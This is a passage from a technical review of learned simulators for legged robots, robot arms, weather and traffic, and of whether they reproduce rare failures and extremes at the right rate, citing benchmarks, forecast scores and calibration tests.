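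Each predictor also has a standard deviation σ of its own, meant to represent real randomness in the robot's motion. The training program draws a random value around the predicted mean μ and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value y. On average, that penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

The second term is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the data contain, so training removes the randomness. The likelihood loss described earlier prevents this because it becomes very large when σ is much smaller than the actual error. In the released model, the one-step prediction error was 1,827 times as large as σ. The model could represent a range of next states but had in effect learned to predict only one, which is another way training can eliminate rare outcomes. Switching to the likelihood loss stopped the collapse, but σ then stayed almost the same for every input, so it was still not useful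 as a warning.

### Too many falls, and a test with a trusted policy

To see whether broader data would help, Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model. A quarter came from earlier policies, many of which fell often, and a fifth came from heavily disturbed or random motion. Simulators trained on these data showed falls too often. The table shows the results of running the developers' policy, which falls about once in 80 episodes in the physics model, in five simulators. The last column compares how well the policy followed its speed commands in each simulator with how well it followed them in the physics model.

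| Simulator | Error at 1 step | Error at 100 steps | Simulated episodes with a fall | Command following, relative to physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0% | 87% |
| Trained on 6 million transitions | 0.101 | 0.393 | 23% | 30% |
| Same, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.280 | 39% | 47% |
| Trained on 10,000 transitions | 0.130 | 0.432 | 53% | 35% |
| Same, trained twice as long | 0.140 | 0.381 | 55% | 53% |

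The simulator with the lowest error at both horizons made a competent policy fall in 39% of episodes. When a new policy trained in the first 6-million-transition simulator, the simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one over 2,000 updates. The five predictors disagreed so much that the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy did best by ending the episode at once.

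This is weak evidence against adding falls to the data, because Singh later found two mistakes in how these simulators were trained. The program scaled the state variables differently from the original, which gave body tilt too little weight, and training covered only about a tenth of the data.

Singh calls the comparison in the table a walk test. Before training new policies, an engineer runs a trusted policy in the simulator and checks whether it behaves as it does in the reference environment. To find out whether the test predicts the quality of new policies, Singh made 18 copies of the released model, fine-tuned each for 5 to 320 steps on data from the physics model, and trained two or three policies in each copy. The policies' score measured how closely the robot followed its commands and dropped to zero after a fall. Counting falls alone would have been misleading, since in an earlier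 comparison the policies trained in the two most heavily damaged simulators never fell because they stood still.

All 18 copies predicted the physics better than the released model, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Ranking the 19 simulators from most to least accurate at eight steps therefore put them partly in reverse order, with a correlation of about −0.4 with the policies' scores. The walk test's correlation with those scores was 0.79 when Singh measured how well the trusted policy followed its commands, and 0.84 when Singh measured the spread of the five predictions.

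These correlations may overstate the value of the test. All 19 simulators are fine-tuned copies of the released model, in which the trusted policy already walked well, so the test may mostly measure how far fine-tuning moved each copy from that model. The correlations also come from a secondary analysis, and the study's main comparisons between other checks were inconclusive.

The walk test also can't detect missing falls, because a trusted policy almost never falls and a simulator in which falls are impossible would look correct on that point. In the released model, the trusted policy never fell, which is close to the true rate, but the model also missed all eight real falls of another policy. To find missing falls, an engineer has to run a policy that is known to fall.

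The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh built the physics model by hand, had to approximate the robot's motors, and did no hardware tests. The rebuilt simulators learned from 0.13% as much data as the original developers reported using. Training was also short, and the robot still fell in 31% to 45% of episodes under the best policies in the main comparison.

### Why and where simulated robot arms fail

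Engineers use video simulators for robot arms mainly to estimate how often a policy will succeed before they try it on a robot. The policy chooses actions based on generated camera images, and the simulator produces the next images from those actions. Someone then judges from the finished video whether the task succeeded. A simulator can give roughly the right success rate while showing the wrong failures.

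Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video simulators for this fault in *WorldFailBench*. They fine-tuned each from a published model for 60,000 steps on the same expert data. Most of their results use RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot, as the reference environment. They ran five policies on 20 tasks there, with 50 episodes for each policy-task pair. Each video simulator started from the same first image as the reference episode, but the two could then diverge because the policy reacted to different images.

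Two experts labelled each failure with a reason and a stage. A planning failure means that the robot chose the wrong object or the wrong order of steps. An execution failure means that it attempted the right step and did it badly, for example by dropping the object. Let f_ref(c) be the share of all reference episodes that fail for reason c, and f_sim(c) the share in the video simulator. The error in failure reasons is

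½ Σ |f_ref(c) − f_sim(c)|,

summed over the two reasons. Stages are parts of a task, such as reaching, grasping and placing. For these, Zhang and colleagues add the absolute differences without dividing, so the error can range from 0 to 2.

One policy had to arrange three blocks by size. In the reference environment, 66% of its episodes failed while it was grasping the small block and 16% while it was placing a block. In DreamDojo, a video simulator, those shares were 6% and 46%. Overall, 88% of the reference episodes and 76% of the simulated ones failed. These totals were fairly close, but the stage error was 1.12. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on how the policy placed blocks, when the main problem was how it grasped them.

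Even the reference environment gives slightly different results when the same policies run twice. Zhang and colleagues measured that variation and used it as a baseline. The table gives the range across the seven simulators. The last two rows are for changes to the scene, explained in the next part.

| Measure on RoboTwin | Seven video simulators | Reference environment run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Error in failure reasons | 15.9–33.5 points | 6.1 points |
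| Error in failure stages (0 to 2) | 0.63–0.82 | 0.09 |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of stage failures across policies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Direction of a change in success rate correct | 26–76% | 95–100% |
| Error in the size of that change | 46–72 points | 0.5–2 points |

Of the simulators, DW05 best reproduced which policies succeed more often. Its correlation was 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for stage failures. Each correlation is based on only five policies, although averaging over tasks reduces the noise.

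Cutting rollouts short does not explain the errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave 3,500 failed simulated episodes more time, only 17 succeeded. They also tested six of the simulators against 400 episodes on a real humanoid robot, which swept up trash and collected clothes. In that test, the average error in failure reasons was between 9 and 24 points.

### When a small change makes a policy fail

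Many failures occur only under certain conditions. A policy may pick up a cup reliably but fail when the cup is a few centimetres further away. Zhang and colleagues looked for such changes in performance by varying an object's position, orientation or size in small steps. They ran the policy ten times under each condition and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which its success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. Selecting pairs for their large differences tends to exaggerate those differences, so they then ran every condition ten more times and used only the new results.

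The video simulators often predicted the wrong direction of change. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven simulators predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across all 60 pairs, 400 of the seven simulators' 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change. These predictions are not independent, because all seven simulators were tested on the same pairs.

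Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors can make a policy look more robust than it is. But the 95.2% figure alone is not evidence of optimism. The method selects pairs with large changes, so a simulator that responds weakly or at random will understate most of them. For example, no prediction can overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. Even a pessimistic simulator, in which the policy always fails, would understate every change.

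That is close to what happened on LIBERO, a conventional simulator of a one-armed robot. Turning a book on the table from 40 to 50 degrees lowered the true success rate from 100% to 70%, but three video simulators predicted 0% at both angles. In another LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference episodes, but in 98% to 100% of the episodes DreamDojo generated. The same group of simulators, fine-tuned by the same procedure, can therefore produce far too many failures as well as too few.

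### Failed actions shown as successes

A more direct test for optimism gives the simulator actions that should fail and checks whether its video shows them failing. *MiraBench* (2026) includes such a test, as well as tests of whether simulated objects obey physics and whether the robot follows its commands. People made 16,704 judgements about 906 videos, and automatic judges based on those judgements then helped to assess 12 versions of robot simulators. The paper concludes that optimism is widespread, and that neither larger models nor further training reliably made simulators better at showing failures. Picture quality was also a poor guide to whether a video followed the robot's actions.

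*MiraBench* covers only short tabletop tasks, and its altered actions represent only some of the ways to fail. Two other papers found a similar bias. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that four released simulators made success-like predictions for verified failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline simulators showed completed tasks after failed grasps, most noticeably where the true success rate was low. This is to be expected, because a policy that nearly always succeeds produces few failures for a simulator to miss.

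Contact between the robot and an object seems to be a common weak point. *RoboWorld* (2026) presents a simulator for evaluating policies and reports that the simulator's visible errors occurred mainly while the robot was handling objects. Whether a grasp holds can depend on a few millimetres or on friction that the camera can't see, so nearly identical images may precede either success or failure.

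The automatic judge that scores the videos can also rate them too highly. On about 100 rollouts, the judge used in *RoboWorld* gave scores about one point higher than people did, on a scale from 0 to 5. It rated some rollouts as successes or near-successes even though almost nothing in the scene had changed. Errors by the simulator and the judge compound. If the simulator turns 20% of failures into successes, and the judge accepts 20% of the remaining failures, the engineer sees only 64% of the original failures.

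Training a policy against an automatic judge can make the judge's errors more common. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* describes an experiment in which a policy trained in LIBERO, a simulator with accurate physics, but received its reward from an automatic judge. At first, the judge misclassified about 8% of failures as successes. Over roughly 300 updates, the policy's true success rate rose from about 55% to 70%, but the share of failures misclassified as successes rose to about 30%. True success then stopped improving and later declined, while the success rate measured by the judge stayed high. The simulator showed the failures correctly, so the error arose only when the judge converted the videos into rewards.

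### Failures from a simulator fine-tuned on successes

Prophet, the simulator presented in that paper, could still show an arm stopping short of its target after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings. The paper also shows failed grasps on LIBERO, but the fine-tuning data there included rollouts from a trained policy, which probably contained failures. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) gives further examples of a video simulator producing failures when its input actions are wrong.

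Broad pretraining could plausibly explain the BRIDGE examples. Prophet began as a general video generator with 2 billion parameters and then trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots. During pretraining, it could have learned how objects behave when a gripper misses them, and kept that knowledge through fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test this explanation. On their own robot data, pretraining reduced the error in simulated motion by about 15%, but they didn't compare how often the simulator showed failures with and without pretraining. They also didn't report how many pretraining trajectories were failures.

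Some kinds of failure are also easier than others to learn from successful runs. If the commands stop the arm above a cup, the simulator only has to follow those commands and leave the cup where it is, and successful runs can teach it to do both. Predicting that a cup will slip from a gripper that closed in nearly the right place is harder, because the outcome depends on details of the contact. A fall by a walking robot is more like the slip. Prophet's ability to show an arm missing its target is therefore weak evidence that a simulator trained on successful walking could learn to show falls.

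The paper calls Prophet's failures "calibrated" but gives no failure rates to support this, and one of its own experiments gives reason to doubt it. The researchers edited successful action sequences to make them fail, generated videos from them, and used the videos as examples of failure to train a judge. The videos looked plausible, but their statistics differed from those of real failures, and the judge learned to recognise their visual style instead of whether the task had failed.

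Training in Prophet did improve policies. On a real robot arm, the best policy's success rate, averaged over four tasks with 60 trials each, rose from 52% to 82%. Prophet must therefore have distinguished good actions from bad ones often enough to be useful. Its failure rates could still be wrong, because a policy can improve a lot by learning to avoid common mistakes even if the simulator leaves out rare ones. On LIBERO, training in Prophet raised success by 5 points, compared with 10 points for training in the conventional simulator. Training in the conventional simulator also used five times as many updates, so the difference can't be attributed to Prophet's errors alone.

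Zhang and colleagues' seven simulators also started from pretrained models and then trained on expert data. They produced plenty of failures, but often for the wrong reasons, at the wrong stages and at the wrong rates. Pretraining may explain why such simulators can show failures at all, but it did not make their failure rates reliable. To measure Prophet's failure rates, researchers would have to run the same unsuccessful actions many times on the robot and in the simulator, and count each kind of failure separately.

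## Weather models tested on extremes

Learned weather models are simulators with unusually good data for checking rare events. A network such as FourCastNet takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats. We can use these models to test whether a simulator produces rare outcomes as often and as strongly as they really occur, but not to study model exploitation, because no agent acts in them. Most of these outcomes, such as record heat, are in the tail of a continuous quantity rather than forming a separate mode as a slip does.

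Researchers usually train and test these models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 and also runs physics-based forecasts, which calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion. The same equations apply when the weather breaks historical records. HRES is ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and its IFS ensemble is a set of 50 forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. Statisticians have been developing scores for probability forecasts since at least 1950, so tests for rare outcomes already exist.

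### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data and tested whether it could still predict them. The full training set covered 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so a reduced set left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 on the five-category hurricane scale. Because this removed a quarter of the samples, a control set left out the same number at random but kept all the strong cyclones. Two more sets left out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all.

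The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, or less than 970 hPa in ERA5. Networks trained on the full or control set predicted the strengthening fairly well, although they underestimated the peak. Forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones barely fell below 980 hPa. If the storm was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the full and control networks reached Category 5, but none from the networks trained without strong cyclones did.

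Average scores did not reveal this failure, because all the networks were about equally accurate on global weather and on cyclones of Category 1 and 2. The experiment is clear evidence that a gap in the training data can remove an event from a simulator's output, because the networks differed only in that data. The tendency of such networks to predict averages can't explain the difference, since they all had the same training objective.

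Strong storms outside the tropics remained in the reduced training set and had equally low pressures, but they did not help. They get their energy differently, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. Cyclones from another ocean were more useful. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that the Western Pacific test storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on the full set. A local gap in a recording may therefore matter less if the same kind of event occurs elsewhere in the data.

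Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted winds balanced the pressure differences around each storm, as the laws of motion require. The winds near the centre did not, and the full networks did no better than those trained without strong cyclones. Enforcing this physical law might therefore not restore the missing storms. The study covers one type of event and one fairly old model. The researchers expect the result to carry over to newer models, which learn in a similar way, but did not test any.

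### Records in 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested models on events that broke records set in their training data, without deliberately removing any events from that data. For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. The ERA5 data for 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heat wave can account for many of these, because each place and time counts separately.

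The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole year, all three had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

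Longer-range forecasts show a similar weakness. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), Decancq, Mortier and colleagues compared six learned models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the smallest average temperature error worldwide, but over most of the globe its temperatures varied 25% to 75% less over time than real ones. It also severely underestimated the extent of extreme heat. All six models identified a smaller share of the extreme heat than ECMWF's physics model did.

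### Why an ideal average forecast looks too mild

Each learned model in these comparisons issues a single forecast of an average or typical outcome, usually the conditional mean. Two studies from October 2026 argue that this and the choice of cases account for much of the apparent failure: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* by Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, and *Beyond the record* by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues.

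Suppose the record at some place is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The ideal forecast of the mean is 39°C. The table shows how this forecast performs when a researcher keeps only the hottest of many such days.

| Days the researcher keeps | Average temperature on those days | Average error of the ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|
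| All days | 39.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 40.5°C | −1.5°C |
| Above 41°C | 41.4°C | −2.4°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.3°C | −3.3°C |

The error grows almost in proportion to the margin, even though the forecast has no cap and is the best possible forecast of the mean. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this underprediction never shrinks as the threshold rises, provided the forecaster's information stays fixed. If only extreme days count, a forecaster can therefore get a better score by exaggerating every day, an incentive statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

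But selection doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the true range of outcomes, it would also average 39°C on the selected days, and its random scatter would give it a larger squared error than the mean forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage. It might have predicted extremes too readily, contained more information about them, or benefited from the data used to check it.

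Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and tried to rule out the first possibility. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors. HRES also did better on curves that account for false alarms.

For temperature, the results depended heavily on the data used to check the forecasts. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice. They checked learned models against ERA5 and checked HRES against the HRES analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against both datasets. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of two-day forecasts on the same set of heat records, which they identified in ERA5.

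| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C |

The ranking reverses between the two columns, although the forecasts and events are the same. For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records whichever reference data the forecasts were checked against. The choice of reference also doesn't fully explain the temperature results, because Zhang and colleagues found HRES ahead even when they checked it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis alone.

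A forecast that is too mild can still contain the information a user needs. In the example above, a record follows 16% of 39°C forecasts, and a user with enough past forecasts could learn this. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies this idea by fitting the best relation between each model's forecasts and the outcomes. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, even at record levels. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the models contain similar amounts of information, and that their ranking depends mostly on whether a score penalises misses or false alarms more.

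Such an adjustment comes too late for a simulator that replaces its environment, because the next step starts from the mild state the model produced and an agent in the simulation would never experience the extreme.

### Scores that count misses and false alarms

Probabilistic models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, as the IFS does, which avoids the problem of comparing a mean with a single physical run. Judging them requires scores that assess the whole distribution. Suppose the record is 40°C, a four-member ensemble predicts 37, 38, 39 and 41°C, and the temperature reaches 42°C. One of the four members exceeds the record, but all are below the observed temperature.

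The ensemble gives a new record a 25% chance, so its Brier score is (0.25 − 1)², or 0.56. If no record had occurred, the score would have been 0.06. Lower is better. The Brier score ignores how far the temperature exceeds the record. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the temperatures themselves:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution F. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, here 3.25°C. The second corrects for the spread of the ensemble, here 0.81°C, which gives a CRPS of 2.44°C. For a single forecast, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

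Averaged over a year, the CRPS mostly measures performance on ordinary days. The threshold-weighted CRPS focuses on the tail by raising every forecast and observed value below a threshold to that threshold before computing the score. With a threshold of 40°C, the ensemble becomes 40, 40, 40 and 41°C, and it scores 1.56°C if the temperature reaches 42°C. If the temperature reaches only 36°C, the observed value is also raised to 40°C, and the score is 0.06°C, a small penalty for the one member that predicted a record.

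An ensemble whose hottest member is 40°C instead of 41°C leaves out the record. It scores 2.00°C if the temperature reaches 42°C and zero if it reaches 36°C. Leaving out the record worsens the score by 0.44°C in the first case and improves it by 0.06°C in the second. If these are the only two outcomes, the ensemble that includes the record has the better average score whenever 42°C occurs more than one time in eight. The average also includes ordinary days, so predicting a record every day doesn't improve it.

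Scores combine several kinds of error, so researchers check calibration separately. In a rank histogram, they count how many ensemble members lie below each outcome. With four members there are five possible ranks, and each should occur on a fifth of days. If the outcome is above every member much more often than that, the ensemble is too cool or too narrow. For a continuous forecast, the equivalent is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome y. Over many days, the PIT should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

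Extremes are so rare that either histogram can look flat even when the predicted tail is wrong. Tail calibration therefore has two conditions. First, events above the threshold must occur as often as the forecasts predict on average. If an ensemble gives a 25% chance of a record on each of 100 days, records should occur on about 25 of them. Second, the margins by which records are broken must follow the predicted distribution, so that half of them are larger than the forecast's median margin. Researchers test this with a PIT histogram of the margins alone.

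### Probabilistic models on record heat

Wessel and colleagues applied these tools to forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. They compared the IFS ensemble, both raw and with a standard statistical correction, to two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen (the operational version of a diffusion model called GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, which was trained on the CRPS. They defined a record as a temperature above the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017 at the same place, month and hour. They checked the forecasts against the HRES analysis.

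The first and last columns of figures below are for forecasts three days ahead. The middle column gives the range from 12 hours to five days.

| Ensemble | Observed records divided by forecast records | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 1.48 | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 11–21% | 21% |
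| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 24% |

A ratio of 1.48 means that the physics-based IFS gave record heat only about two-thirds of the probability it should have had. The learned models' ratios were close to 1, and their predicted margins were also well calibrated. On 19 July 2022, London's temperature broke the local record and exceeded every IFS ensemble member in forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, whereas the learned models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

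The share of records above every member is the weakest of these measures, because it again includes only cases that turned out extreme. Suppose a certain level of heat occurs 1% of the time, and a 50-member ensemble samples correctly from the long-run distribution of temperatures but uses no information about today's weather. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated, yet 79% of the hot cases would be above every member. An ensemble can also lower its share by predicting too many records. The corrected IFS has the lowest share in the table but predicts about 39% more records than occur. The occurrence ratios and Brier scores are stronger evidence because they account for false alarms.

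The result also depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the advantage of the learned models was inconsistent, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models improved the Brier score for records by 7% to 10% at three days and by 16% to 19% at three and a half days. However, 50% to 52% of the station records still exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS.

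These results cover one variable in one year. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to predict than wind or rain. According to Physics World, the team behind the 2020 comparison is now testing probabilistic models as well.

### Deeper records and false alarms

A model could predict a temperature just above the record but miss one far beyond it. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on weather from 2022 with four learned ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They measured how far an event exceeded the record in units of k, the local year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum. The table gives the improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS over the IFS ensemble, with ERA5 as the reference. Negative values mean the learned model was worse.

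| Event and lead time | Range over the four models at the record (k = 0) | Range far beyond the record (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

For heat, the models' advantage over the IFS grew with depth, the opposite of what we would expect from a cap. The results for wind were less favourable. At the record and two days ahead, three models improved on the IFS by 16% to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At k = 2 and ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the IFS. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS at every depth and lead time.

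The better heat scores don't show that the learned models were better at producing record heat when it occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues divided each improvement into a part from cases with a record and a part from cases without one. For WeatherNext 2 at two days and k = 0, about 99% of the improvement came from cases without a record, where the model gave less probability to records that did not happen. For the other three models, 54% to 58% of the improvement came from such cases.

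At k = 2, the IFS predicted 8.3 times as many heat events as occurred, so another model could score better mainly by predicting fewer. ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 predicted about two-thirds as many as occurred, while U-Cast and GenCast-mini predicted more than twice as many. All four scored better than the IFS. A simulator can therefore outscore the IFS while leaving out a third of the most extreme events. The evidence is limited, because only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the threshold, and several may belong to the same heat wave.

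This excess seems to contradict the other study, in which the IFS predicted too few heat records, but the two studies used different grids, depths and references. ERA5 has a slightly different climate from the newer model behind the IFS, so a threshold from ERA5 can be too easy or too hard for the IFS to cross. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that part of the growing advantage for heat may come from this mismatch. When they used the HRES analysis instead, three of the four models were generally worse than the IFS at the record itself, but the upward trend with depth largely remained.

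The results for cold are better evidence that learned models can produce the extreme itself. Two days ahead and with k = 2, all four had lower losses than the IFS on the cold extremes that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average loss on these was 0.38°C, about half the IFS's 0.74°C.

### Cyclones in the right place but too weak

Tropical cyclones involve wind, the hardest variable, and are the type of event missing from the FourCastNet experiment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three probabilistic models with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it used GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5. For the other 53, from 2025, it used the operational GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, which had received further training on the HRES analysis.

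The learned models predicted the cyclones' paths better than the IFS did. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both also placed the regions of strongest wind more accurately, but they underestimated the peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Rank histograms for the learned models also showed calibration errors.

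The training data is a likely cause of this weakness. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the two operational models kept intensities close to those in ERA5 despite their further training. Training data can therefore include every occurrence of an event and still lead a simulator to underestimate its intensity. Selection could explain part of the weakness, since the test includes only storms whose observed winds reached hurricane strength, but the same selection applied to the IFS, which had less bias. Predicting a conditional mean can't explain it, because these models don't aim at one.

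The study can't establish how often the models invent cyclones, because it began every forecast with a storm that really formed.

### Generating a storm that was not in the data

StormGen, a diffusion model of rainfall in southeast Texas, generates a whole storm from its first hours of rain. It gives a more hopeful result for events missing from the record. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), Tsao, Chaney and colleagues ranked storms by duration and peak intensity combined, and removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from training. They then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall.

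For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms. In a separate test, the model received one hour of Harvey's rain and generated 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours. The available record of the storm covers 71 hours.

This differs from the FourCastNet result, but the tasks also differ. Tsao and colleagues withheld extreme combinations, so the training data may still have contained storms that were very long or very intense but not both. They also told the model to generate a storm from an extreme category, defined from the remaining data. The test shows that the model can produce such storms when told to, but not how often it would produce them otherwise, which a simulator needs to get right. Tsao and colleagues warn users to treat the generated storms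 as scenarios, not as extra years of record. The generated storms also tend to be longer and wetter, which biases any frequency estimate based on them.

### From short forecasts to centuries of simulated weather

A weather model could make perfect three-day forecasts and still produce extremes at the wrong rate when it runs freely. A forecast starts from real observations, which may already contain the beginnings of the extreme. Suppose a type of heat wave forms once every 20 years and lasts ten days. A model that continues these heat waves correctly but never starts one would still get seven of the ten days right in three-day forecasts. In a 10,000-year simulation, it would produce none of the roughly 500 heat waves that should occur.

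Longer forecasts depend more on the model's own behaviour, and their event frequencies were less reliable in some cases. Van Velthoven and colleagues reported that, ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 predicted 5.3 times as many wind events at k = 2 as occurred, and GenCast-mini predicted 6.9 times as many. A free-running model could therefore produce too many extremes as well as too few.

Researchers already use free-running models to estimate events far rarer than any record can show. Such estimates can inform the design of dams, which must withstand rainfall with an extremely low yearly probability. In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) generated 10,560 years of weather with ACE2, a learned climate model trained on ERA5, and used 83 years of ERA5 data for comparison. A 1-in-1,000-year rainfall event at a given place has a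 92% chance of being absent from an 83-year record.

As the simulation grew longer, its heaviest daily rainfall exceeded the ERA5 maximum at more and more locations across the United States. ACE2 can therefore produce heavier rainfall at a location than its training data contains there, but this doesn't show that these events occur at the right rate. Paciorek and Cooley examined the tail by fitting a standard distribution to the 499 wettest days at each location. The distribution's shape parameter is positive for a heavy tail and negative if rainfall has an upper limit. It was negative at 56% of locations, whereas earlier analyses of rainfall generally found positive values.

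The earlier analyses may have been wrong. Short records force researchers to include many moderately wet days, and including more such days also raised the shape parameter in the ACE2 data. Alternatively, ACE2 may produce too little of the most extreme rain, which is plausible because smooth generators tend to have light tails. The simulation can't separate these explanations, because all the data for this comparison come from ACE2. Running it for another 10,000 years would reduce the random error in the estimates but not any bias. Paciorek and Cooley say that their estimates depend on ACE2 mimicking real weather well, and that more work is needed to establish that it does.

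Sun and colleagues raised the same concern after their cyclone experiment. If a model can't learn the strongest storms from weaker ones, its training record limits what we can learn from it about those storms, however many years it simulates. They propose measuring this directly by comparing a long run of a learned model with hundreds of years of output from a physics-based climate model. The learned model could train on a few decades of that output, and the remaining centuries would show how often each extreme should occur. Guided sampling, which a later section describes, can reduce the computation needed to simulate events such as heat waves, but it doesn't replace this comparison.

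## Simulated road users and chatbot users checked against real behaviour

Some learned simulators imitate people instead of physics. A traffic simulator supplies the other drivers when engineers test a self-driving car, and a language model can play the customer when they test a chatbot. No known equations predict what a driver or a customer will do, so engineers have to check these simulators against records of what people have done, including how often they crashed or sent an angry reply.

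### Traffic with no crashes and traffic with too many

Older traffic simulators follow hand-written rules for keeping distance and changing lanes, and these rules usually prevent collisions. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), a simulated self-driving car made 5 million drives of 400 metres in SUMO, a widely used simulator of this kind, without an accident. The same car had 276 accidents in 5 million drives through traffic modelled on recorded human driving.

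Learned simulators often make the opposite error and produce too many crashes. Their training data contain almost no crashes, and small prediction errors can steer simulated cars into each other. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 4.7% and 5.5% for two learned simulators on nine-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. On another dataset, *AutoWorld* (2026) had a collision rate of 8%, compared with 24% for the next-best simulator. Human drivers in the United States crash about once per million miles, according to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a car driving at 30 miles per hour would crash in about one nine-second scene in 13 million. Part of the gap may come from counting slight overlaps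 between vehicle outlines as collisions, but the simulated rates are still far too high.

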